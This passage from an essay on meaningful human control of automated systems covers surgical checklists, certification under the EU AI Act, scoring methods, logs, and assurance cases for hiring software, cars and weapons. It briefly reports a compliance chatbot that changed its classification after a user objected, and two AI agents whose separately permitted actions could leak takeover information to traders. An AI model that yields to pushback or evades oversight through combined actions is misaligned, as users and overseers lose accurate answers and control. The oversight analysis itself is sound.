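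Some structures do make a difference. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied how diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces affected the share of women and Black people in management over three decades. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had little effect. Making particular people or committees responsible for progress brought the broadest gains. The researchers could compare the programmes' effects only because employers had to report the make-up of their workforce each year.

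The legal scholar Ari Waldman extends Edelman's argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argues that companies reduce their duty to protect people's data to producing documents, such as privacy policies and impact assessments, and that regulators come to accept the documents as compliance. His *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on interviews with scores of technology workers and on internal documents. Such interviews can show how a duty narrows as it passes from lawyers to engineers, but not what proportion of companies behave this way.

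A company can pass a compliance check despite a privacy failure, as Facebook did. Its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required outside assessors to check its privacy programme regularly. The accounting firm PwC reported that the company's controls were working effectively over the two years to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on its users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

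### When a checklist is useful

The most successful example in medicine comes from intensive care. In a study led by Peter Pronovost, American hospitals used a short list of steps for inserting catheters into large veins. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* The programme also allowed staff to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in emergencies, and regularly told the teams their infection rates so they could see whether their effort was working.

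The surgical checklist depends more on conversation, because some of its items are useful only if people answer each other. A study of 591 operations, summarised in the trade publication Periop Leader, measured both whether teams covered the items and whether they did so purposefully. Coverage was about 96 per cent in operations with and without delays, but purposeful completion was slightly lower in those with delays, at 77.1 against 80.5 per cent. The difference is small and may not be causal, but a record of ticked boxes would not have shown it. The developers who designed a fairness checklist with Madaio and colleagues also wanted items that start discussions.

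Teams also seem more willing to use a list they have adapted. ECRI (2014), an American patient safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised its use of the checklist from 30 to 96 per cent of operations in two years. Staff had customised the items, clarified who did what and standardised the procedure, so adaptation was only part of the change. In Ontario, the type of checklist made no substantial difference, although only nine hospitals reported using one of their own. Adaptation also carries a risk, since teams may find it easiest to remove an item that embarrasses a senior surgeon.

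Independent observers would have noticed that the nurses were ticking boxes in advance. In the pilot study, each hospital had a data collector with no clinical duties, whereas Ontario relied on staff whose managers wanted a high compliance figure. Facey and colleagues suggest abolishing the requirement to record and report compliance. That would spare nurses from signing false records, but it would leave the province with no information. It might be better for outsiders to observe a random sample of operations and give the results to the team, with no penalty for the nurse. If a hospital's funding depended on the sample, Goodhart's law would apply again, and teams would soon perform well for the observers.

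### Carrying the lessons over to human control

Researchers had evidence for some of the items on the surgical checklist before anyone put them on a list. Earlier studies had found, for instance, that giving antibiotics at the right time reduced wound infections by between 33 and 88 per cent. Nobody has comparable evidence that a written moral ODD or a decision log gives people more control. The Delft steering experiment comes closer, but it compared two designs of an override, not cars with and without the four properties.

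Surgery also has an outcome, death, that supporters and sceptics of checklists both accept, so Urbach and Haynes can at least argue about the same number. Control has no agreed measure, and safety is not a substitute for one. A car might crash less often after a software update that nobody responsible for the car understands. The commander in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example had control of her weapon and used it unlawfully. Counting crashes or unlawful attacks would therefore misjudge control in both cases.

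Researchers could instead measure parts of control, such as how many planted errors a manager catches. But people would have to agree on what control consists of before combining these measures into one outcome, and the checklist was supposed to help answer that question.

Even an agreed outcome has to occur often enough to study. For a standard comparison of two groups, a rough formula for the number of cases needed in each is

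n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference to detect. For the fall in complications from 11 to 7 per cent, this gives about 820 patients per group. Suppose instead that a weapon killed civilians by mistake in one attack in 10,000, and that a good checklist halved this rate. Showing the improvement would take about 480,000 attacks in each group. Hiring software makes enough decisions for such a study, provided that somebody can say which rejections were wrong.

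The ways checklists fail carry over much better, because they do not depend on the outcome. A manager who must certify that she reviewed a score is in much the same position as the nurse if answering "no" causes her trouble and answering "yes" does not. Surgical teams skipped the debriefing even though surgeons want their patients to live, and an employer that saves money when managers approve scores unread has less reason to make sure they review them.

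Some of the remedies also apply to weapons. Whoever was present should make the record at the time, and should be able to answer "no" without having to defend the answer. A checklist can also remind skilled people of steps they already accept, as it does in surgery. Before a launch, an operator could test the link that aborts the weapon and tell her commander aloud what would make her use it. The commander could then disagree, or realise that neither of them knows when to abort.

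## Certification: what verifying each property can and cannot establish

Certifying something means formally stating, with the authority to do so, that it meets a set of requirements, as aviation authorities do before a new type of airliner carries passengers. A commander who rehearses an abort with her operator uses a checklist to improve her own control, whereas a certifier uses one to convince people who will never see the system at work. If someone could certify meaningful human control, a hospital or a job applicant could rely on the certificate instead of investigating the software.

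An inspector could use the four properties as a checklist. They would examine the moral ODD, the representations, the ability and authority of the people involved, and the links to their decisions, and certify any system that had all four. Whether anyone should trust the certificate depends on what checking each property establishes about human control of the whole system.

### What follows from a pass or a fail

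Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call tracking and tracing "two necessary conditions" for MHC. Failing a necessary condition rules out MHC, but meeting it does not establish MHC. For example, an inspector who found that nobody understood a system would have refuted the claim that it was under MHC, while one who found somebody who did understand it would only have removed one reason for doubt.

In practice, even a failed inspection does not prove that human control is missing, because the inspector checks the four properties and not the two conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory explains why the conditions are necessary. The properties were chosen because they would help to meet those conditions, and there are usually other ways to meet them. Suppose a doctor writes a small program that sorts her own patients' test results by urgency. She knows where it goes wrong, looks through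 the results it ranks low, and accepts responsibility for its mistakes. She plausibly has control, but a strict inspector would fail her on two properties because she has never written a moral ODD or kept a log.

So a pass and a fail are both evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives their weight, as it did for the force on a Tesla's steering wheel. Suppose half of the systems that apply for a certificate are really under MHC. Of those, 90 per cent pass. Of the others, 30 per cent pass because their documents are in order. These figures are invented. The probability that a certified system is under control is

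(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose that consultants learn what inspectors look for and sell templates, so that 80 per cent of the systems without control pass. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

which is hardly better than the 0.5 that a buyer could have assumed without any certificate. For 1,000 applicants, the figures are:

| | Certificates | Certified without control | Failures | Failed despite control |
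|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaming | 600 | 150 | 400 | 50 |
| After gaming | 850 | 400 | 150 | 50 |

Gaming also makes a failed certification less informative. Before the templates, one in eight systems that failed was under control. Afterwards, one in three is, because many of those still failing are run by people like the doctor, who have control but no paperwork.

Checking four properties provides more evidence than checking one only if someone who can fake one item cannot as easily fake the next. Suppose each property has its own item with the original pass rates, 90 per cent for systems under control and 30 per cent for systems without it, and the results are independent. A system under control passes all four with a probability of about 0.66, and a system without control with a probability of about 0.008, so the probability of control after four passes is about 0.99. The drawback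 is that about a third of the systems under control would fail at least one item. If one consultant writes the moral ODD, the manual, the training record and the log template, a system that passes one item will pass them all, and the probability of control after four passes is only 0.75. An unannounced planted error is harder to fake, because a template that satisfies an inspector of documents does not help a manager who faces one.

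### A score for the tracing condition

An inspector who finds pass or fail too crude could measure how far a system meets a condition. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe an "evaluation cascade" for tracing that Calvert and other members of their project had devised in 2019. An assessor lists the people who might be in control of an automated car and rates them on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top, for four aspects:

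- A, the exercise of operational control over the car;
- B, the involvement of a human;
- C, that person's ability to understand and use the system;
- D, that person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, the assessor takes the highest rating anybody received, then keeps the lower of that rating and the score carried down from the previous aspect. The score after D is the final score. For a car that either a person or the automation can drive, the running score was 5 after A, 4 after B, and 2 after both C and D, so the car got 2 out of 5.

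From the low score, a manufacturer can learn before anyone crashes that somebody is involved in controlling the car, but nobody understands well enough what it does in practice. A better rating for operation cannot make up for that, because the low score carries down.

Taking the highest rating separately for each aspect causes a problem, though, because the ratings can come from different people. In the 2018 paper's weapon example, the programmers and the commanders each lacked one kind of understanding, so their ratings might look like this:

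| | Understands the system (C) | Understands their responsibility (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 5 | 1 |
| Commander | 1 | 5 |

The cascade takes the programmer's 5 for C and the commander's 5 for D. If A and B also scored 5, the weapon would get full marks despite its responsibility gap. Tracing requires one person with both kinds of understanding, so the assessor should take each person's lower rating first and then pick the best person:

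cascade: lowest over aspects of (highest over people) = 5

tracing: highest over people of (lowest over aspects) = 1

The second figure can never be larger than the first, so the cascade's result is either correct or too favorable to the system. This is easy to fix by changing the order of two steps.

Choosing a pass mark is harder. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the theory does not determine how much control somebody needs before it is right to hold them responsible, since this also depends on philosophical, cultural and social questions. A score of 2 out of 5 is plainly a warning, but the method does not establish whether 3 would be enough. The ratings are also an assessor's opinions, and the team accepts that an idea like responsiveness to reasons is always partly qualitative.

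A certifier would also have to find out whether ordinary drivers can reach a decent rating for C. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) hoped that the authorities who license vehicles and drivers would use the analysis in their related paper, *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*. But 11 Dutch driving examiners told members of the project that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars. They urged the researchers not to make monitoring a key part of driving or driver training, because it takes extensive practice and personal characteristics that many people lack. A licence to supervise an automated car might therefore certify a skill that much of the public cannot acquire.

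### Measuring whether a car tracks reasons

Tracking is easier to test through behaviour. The *CARE-Drive* framework (2026) tests whether the driving decisions of vision language models, which interpret images together with text, respond systematically to human reasons the tester has stated. It works for any model, so a certifier could use it on a system whose inner workings nobody can explain. But the tester chooses the reasons, so a good result doesn't establish whether the model responds to reasons she left out.

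A measurement also leaves the certifier with a decision to make. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores a car's possible paths against people's reasons, and the highest-scoring path broke traffic rules. The researchers explain that their framework does not endorse the violation and only reveals a tension between legal compliance and people's wider concerns. That is a reasonable position for a researcher, but a certifier has to decide whether the car passes.

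Another of Suryana's doctoral propositions is that people will never hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". A certificate could cover less than full control, but it would have to state how much control the system is under and in which circumstances, and buyers tend to read only the word "certified".

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act already contains a procedure much like certification. In a conformity assessment, the provider of a high-risk system demonstrates, before selling it, that it meets the Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes: internal control, where the provider assesses itself, and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, which examines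 the provider's documents and quality management. Article 43 of the Act assigns hiring software to internal control, so no outsider has to examine it before an employer starts using it.

The conformity assessment under the EU AI Act comes too early to establish meaningful human control (MHC). A provider assesses its hiring software before an employer has bought it or appointed the recruiter who will oversee it. The assessor can check that the software would let a recruiter intervene, but not whether this recruiter will have the time, training or confidence to do so, which depends on how the employer carries out its duties under Article 26. A certificate of MHC would have to cover the software, the people and the workplace, and be renewed when any of these changed. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but if software keeps learning after its sale, changes that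 the provider planned and documented beforehand do not count as one.

#### The standard on human oversight

Technical standards are meant to make Article 14 more specific. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting these standards, and its plan puts human oversight in one document with logging and transparency. The work was still under way when Buscemi and colleagues wrote in 2025. If the standard required a manual and an override, effective oversight would largely come to mean having those two things for providers, much as Edelman found that judges accepted grievance procedures as proof of equal treatment. Providers would instead have to show how well their overseers catch mistakes if the standard required results from tests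 with planted errors.

#### The postponed duties

The committee has more time because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Until then, a buyer who wants to know whether the human oversight is real has to settle that in the contract.

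### Seven checks and no test

Buscemi and colleagues have meanwhile translated the Act's requirements into methods that an assessor could use now. They sort the methods into controls, which examine processes, safeguards and documents, and tests, which examine how a system behaves under specified conditions. For human oversight they list seven:

- confirm that an operator can take control at any time;
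- assess whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene;
- make sure that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight;
- check that users receive clear information and can refuse consent;
- review whether users can adapt the system to their preferences;
- confirm that users can switch AI functions on and off;
- make sure that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions.

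They classify all seven methods for human oversight as controls, whereas five of the seven for robustness and safety are tests. Engineers put the system under extreme loads, attack it, or inject faults to see whether it recovers. Human oversight could be tested the same way. For example, an employer could inject faults by planting wrong scores among a manager's files. The second oversight method, checking whether operators are able to intervene, seems to call for this kind of test.

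The list has other gaps. Three of the seven methods concern users' choices rather than an overseer's work. None mentions automation bias, although Article 14 does. Buscemi and colleagues also paraphrase the article as requiring "meaningful human control", but its text refers to effective oversight. Under that paraphrase, a provider that passed the seven checks could claim to have shown MHC. But Buscemi and colleagues say that their mapping is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive and that the law could be broken down in other ways, so a regulator could add tests without contradicting them.

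### Online compliance checkers

Small companies may never read such a mapping. Many use free online tools that report which of the Act's duties apply, based on answers to a few questions. The most popular one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) found 45 such tools and examined 12 closely.

Ten of the 12 tools covered the rules on which uses the Act prohibits and which count as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers left these articles out almost entirely. Tao and colleagues explain that a few questions can sort a system into a category, but judging its oversight takes information about how the organisation has designed it.

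They also gave eight of the tools the same six imaginary systems, one of which screened CVs, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word or phrase, such as "may". Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave the user no instruction to carry out. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected.

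Some of this is forgivable, since several tools are offered only for classifying a system, and honest legal advice needs hedges when facts are missing. But two of the 12 also give compliance scores whose basis is not always clear, and these scores may rest only on the user's answers. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may create a "false sense of compliance" and consider them useful only for early orientation.

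### Answering "yes" to every question about a recruiter

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) offers a better tool for hiring. The researchers, who worked with the software and compliance teams of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of requirements with guiding questions for the people who build recruitment software. In their five-stage example, the software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numerical form, scores the match and draws up a shortlist, and then a human recruiter makes the final decision.

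They mean the questions to provoke thought about whether a design is adequate, and a team that spends an afternoon on them may well find its own mistakes, but a team with a launch date can treat them as boxes to tick. Suppose the supplier in the hiring scenario has improved its product since its critics first complained. The software now shows a recruiter every applicant, with a score, an explanation and a recommendation, and nobody gets an invitation or a rejection until she confirms it. The supplier and the employer then answer six yes-or-no questions drawn from Article 14.

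| Question | Truthful answer | A normal working day |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person make the final decision? | Yes, the recruiter confirms each one | She confirms 300 in four hours, or one every 48 seconds |
| Does she know about automation bias? | Yes, her training covered it | She never learns which rejections were mistakes |
| Can she interpret the output? | Yes, every score has an explanation | The explanation restates what the software learned from old ratings |
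| Can she reverse a recommendation? | Yes, if she gives a written reason | Confirming one needs no reason |
| Can she stop the system? | Yes, there is a button | The department wants its shortlist by five o'clock |
| Does the system log her decisions? | Yes, all of them | The log contains 300 confirmations |

The answers can all be true while the recruiter only signs off on recommendations, because the questions cover only what she can do. A seventh question, requiring a number, would change the result: of the last 50 wrong recommendations that the employer planted, how many did she reverse?

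Punzi and colleagues describe technical compliance as "only a first level of conformity" and say that the rest depends on procedures and governance in the organisation that uses the system. They have not yet evaluated the toolkit empirically. They also point out a weakness in the supply chain, where the supplier of recruitment software often builds it on another company's large language model, and that company may not disclose how the model works. The supplier can then pass on only what it has received, so the recruiter who must understand the system's limits depends on a document whose writer did not know them either. This is worse for tracing than an inattentive recruiter, because there may be nobody along the chain who understands why the software prefers one applicant.

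### What a complete log leaves out

The 300 confirmations in the log may not answer the question a court would ask, though they would look reassuring to an inspector. Janssen (2026) explains why in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. He argues that a log can establish a yes-or-no finding about particular events, such as whether a human was able to intervene, only if it meets two conditions. It must classify the recorded events in the terms the law uses, and it must record the relation between events on which the finding depends.

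Suppose the log records that the software rejected an applicant at 14:02 and that the recruiter confirmed the rejection at 14:07. To determine whether she was able to intervene, a judge needs to know whether she had the authority to reverse the rejection at that moment and how long she had before the letter went out. If the log contains neither fact, the judge cannot answer the question from the log alone. Adding more entries of the same kind would not help, and neither would making the log tamper-evident, which shows only that nobody has altered it since.

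Janssen also describes a case in which individually permitted actions can combine into a breach. At a bank, one AI agent is allowed to read confidential papers about a takeover, and another is allowed to message the traders. A breach occurs if information from the papers reaches the traders, but a log that lists the two actions separately cannot show whether this happened. An inspector who certified each agent individually would have the same difficulty.

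Some properties can be checked only by comparing several possible runs of a program, so no record of a single run can verify them, however detailed. Computer scientists call these hyperproperties. Tracking seems to be one, because it concerns what the software would have done with a different applicant, and the log of one interview cannot show that.

Janssen claims only that his two features are necessary. A record that has both can still be incomplete or false, and he excludes evaluative matters such as fairness. He has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts try to settle the same cases. The first panel gets a bare log, the second gets a log that shows how events derive from one another, and the third gets the full set of classifications and relations. If the first panel did as well as the third, his criterion would be false or trivial. He has not reported any results.

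### Asking the provider to bet on its overseers

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, objects to all these inspections on the ground that Article 14 requires a capability, while a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether someone received training. He cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans with the help of AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with that help, and a regulator could hardly have predicted this from their training records.

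His alternative is a promise to pay. A provider that sells human backup for an AI system knows better than its clients whether the backup works. If it promises compensation for every failure that its people should have caught, the promise will cost it little if they are good and a lot if they are not. A provider with no real backup would therefore avoid making it. The promise has to be larger than the loss, because clients cannot prove every failure. If they can prove 40 per cent of failures, full compensation on average requires

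payment ≥ loss / 0.4 = 2.5 × loss

Courts in many countries refuse to enforce agreed payments that far exceed the actual loss, and the provider must also be able to pay. Much of the paper models mathematically how high the courts' limit might settle. Bauer chose the model's figures to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and he knows of no court that has yet accepted his reasoning about human backup.

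A promise like this would be harder to fake than a training record, but it would be made to the employer who bought the software. An applicant whom the recruiter wrongly rejected has no contract with anyone. A provider could also decide that occasional payouts cost less than employing attentive people, in which case clients would be compensated but nobody would be in control.

### Certifying the machine instead

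In 2019, Mary Cummings, an American engineer and former navy pilot, proposed replacing meaningful human control over weapons with meaningful human certification. As Calvert summarises her case, people make mistakes when they work with automation, and automated systems do some tasks better than people do, so authorities should certify systems for those tasks. Designers have to decide where control should lie, and the certifier should examine that decision too. The people responsible for a system would also need training and a certificate. In a version for offensive weapons that Skeete published in 2021, a high-level official makes the strategic decision to attack, and a system that engages targets better than people do carries it out.

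The proposal has much in its favour. It removes the need for an operator who has only three seconds to use a veto. It is consistent with the experiments in which people with the final say made a superior machine's results worse. Engineers also know how to measure performance, at least in principle.

In practice the measuring is hard. Calvert, following Skeete, reports that nobody has settled how well a system must perform, and that engineers lack established methods for finding both the errors in which a system does something wrong and those in which it misses something. A simple calculation shows the scale of the problem. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a single mistake, since

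0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials must resemble battlefield conditions, which the enemy will try to make different from those tested. After a significant software update, the testers arguably have to start again.

A low error rate also doesn't establish who is responsible for the remaining mistakes. If a certified weapon makes half as many mistakes as soldiers do, fewer civilians die, which matters more than any theory of responsibility, but the families of those killed still want to know who answers for the attack. Calvert replies that certification is part of MHC, not an alternative to it. The certifier is one of the humans to whom people can trace what the system does, and the system must still follow human reasons. He thinks Cummings was criticising a version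 of the concept that engineers have since extended.

If he is right, a certifier must understand what the weapon can do, accept that she will answer for it, and have the power to refuse or withdraw a certificate. An official who approves a file because the test report has the right headings meets none of these requirements, and the responsibility gap then arises at certification instead of on the battlefield.

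### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated quality in a stated context. Operators of offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have long written them about safety, under the name of safety cases. A checklist puts the same questions to every system. In an assurance case, the author makes a claim about one system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, along with the reason why that evidence supports the claim. For the employer with the 300 confirmations, it might begin like this:

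- **Main claim.** Recruiters at this firm control who gets an interview.
- **They notice wrong recommendations.** In three months they reversed 45 of 60 planted errors, most of them late in the day.
- **They can disagree without harm to themselves.** The firm sets no targets for speed, and it has interviewed recruiters who reversed many scores.
- **Somebody understands the scores and answers for them.** The head of recruitment predicted the software's ratings for 40 new applicants, with few mistakes, and suspended it in March when the ratings drifted.
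- **Known doubt.** Nobody has tested applicants who speak in a second language.

A case of this form suits MHC better than a checklist does. It can cover the software, the people and the workplace together, and it allows for matters of degree and for doubt. A reader can challenge any step, for instance by pointing out that somebody planted the errors in a quiet season. She can also see how much confidence falls when claims are combined. If the main claim needs all three smaller claims and she is 90 per cent sure of each, she should be only about 73 per cent sure of the main one, assuming the doubts are independent.

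Written cases also have drawbacks. Two experts may read the same case and disagree, and a company trying to sell its product will call that arbitrary. Writing a case takes weeks, and so does reading it properly.

The strongest objection is that assurance cases become paperwork themselves. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had completed a safety case not long before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as an exercise in filling in documents. They had an argument, evidence and an independent adviser, but these did not help because nobody was really asking whether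 the aircraft was safe.

Nancy Leveson, an American specialist in system safety, thinks the form of a safety case invites bias, because an author who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find some. She suggests asking people to show that the system is unsafe. For meaningful human control, a regulator could require the supplier to set out the best argument that nobody is in control of its software, and then to answer it. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system. He proposed calling them risk cases, so that nobody would begin by assuming the conclusion.

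These changes make an empty case harder to write and easier to spot, but they still require a reviewer who knows the field and has the authority to reject a case. An official who receives 200 cases a year and has never rejected one will soon just look for the headings she expects, and suppliers will learn to include them.
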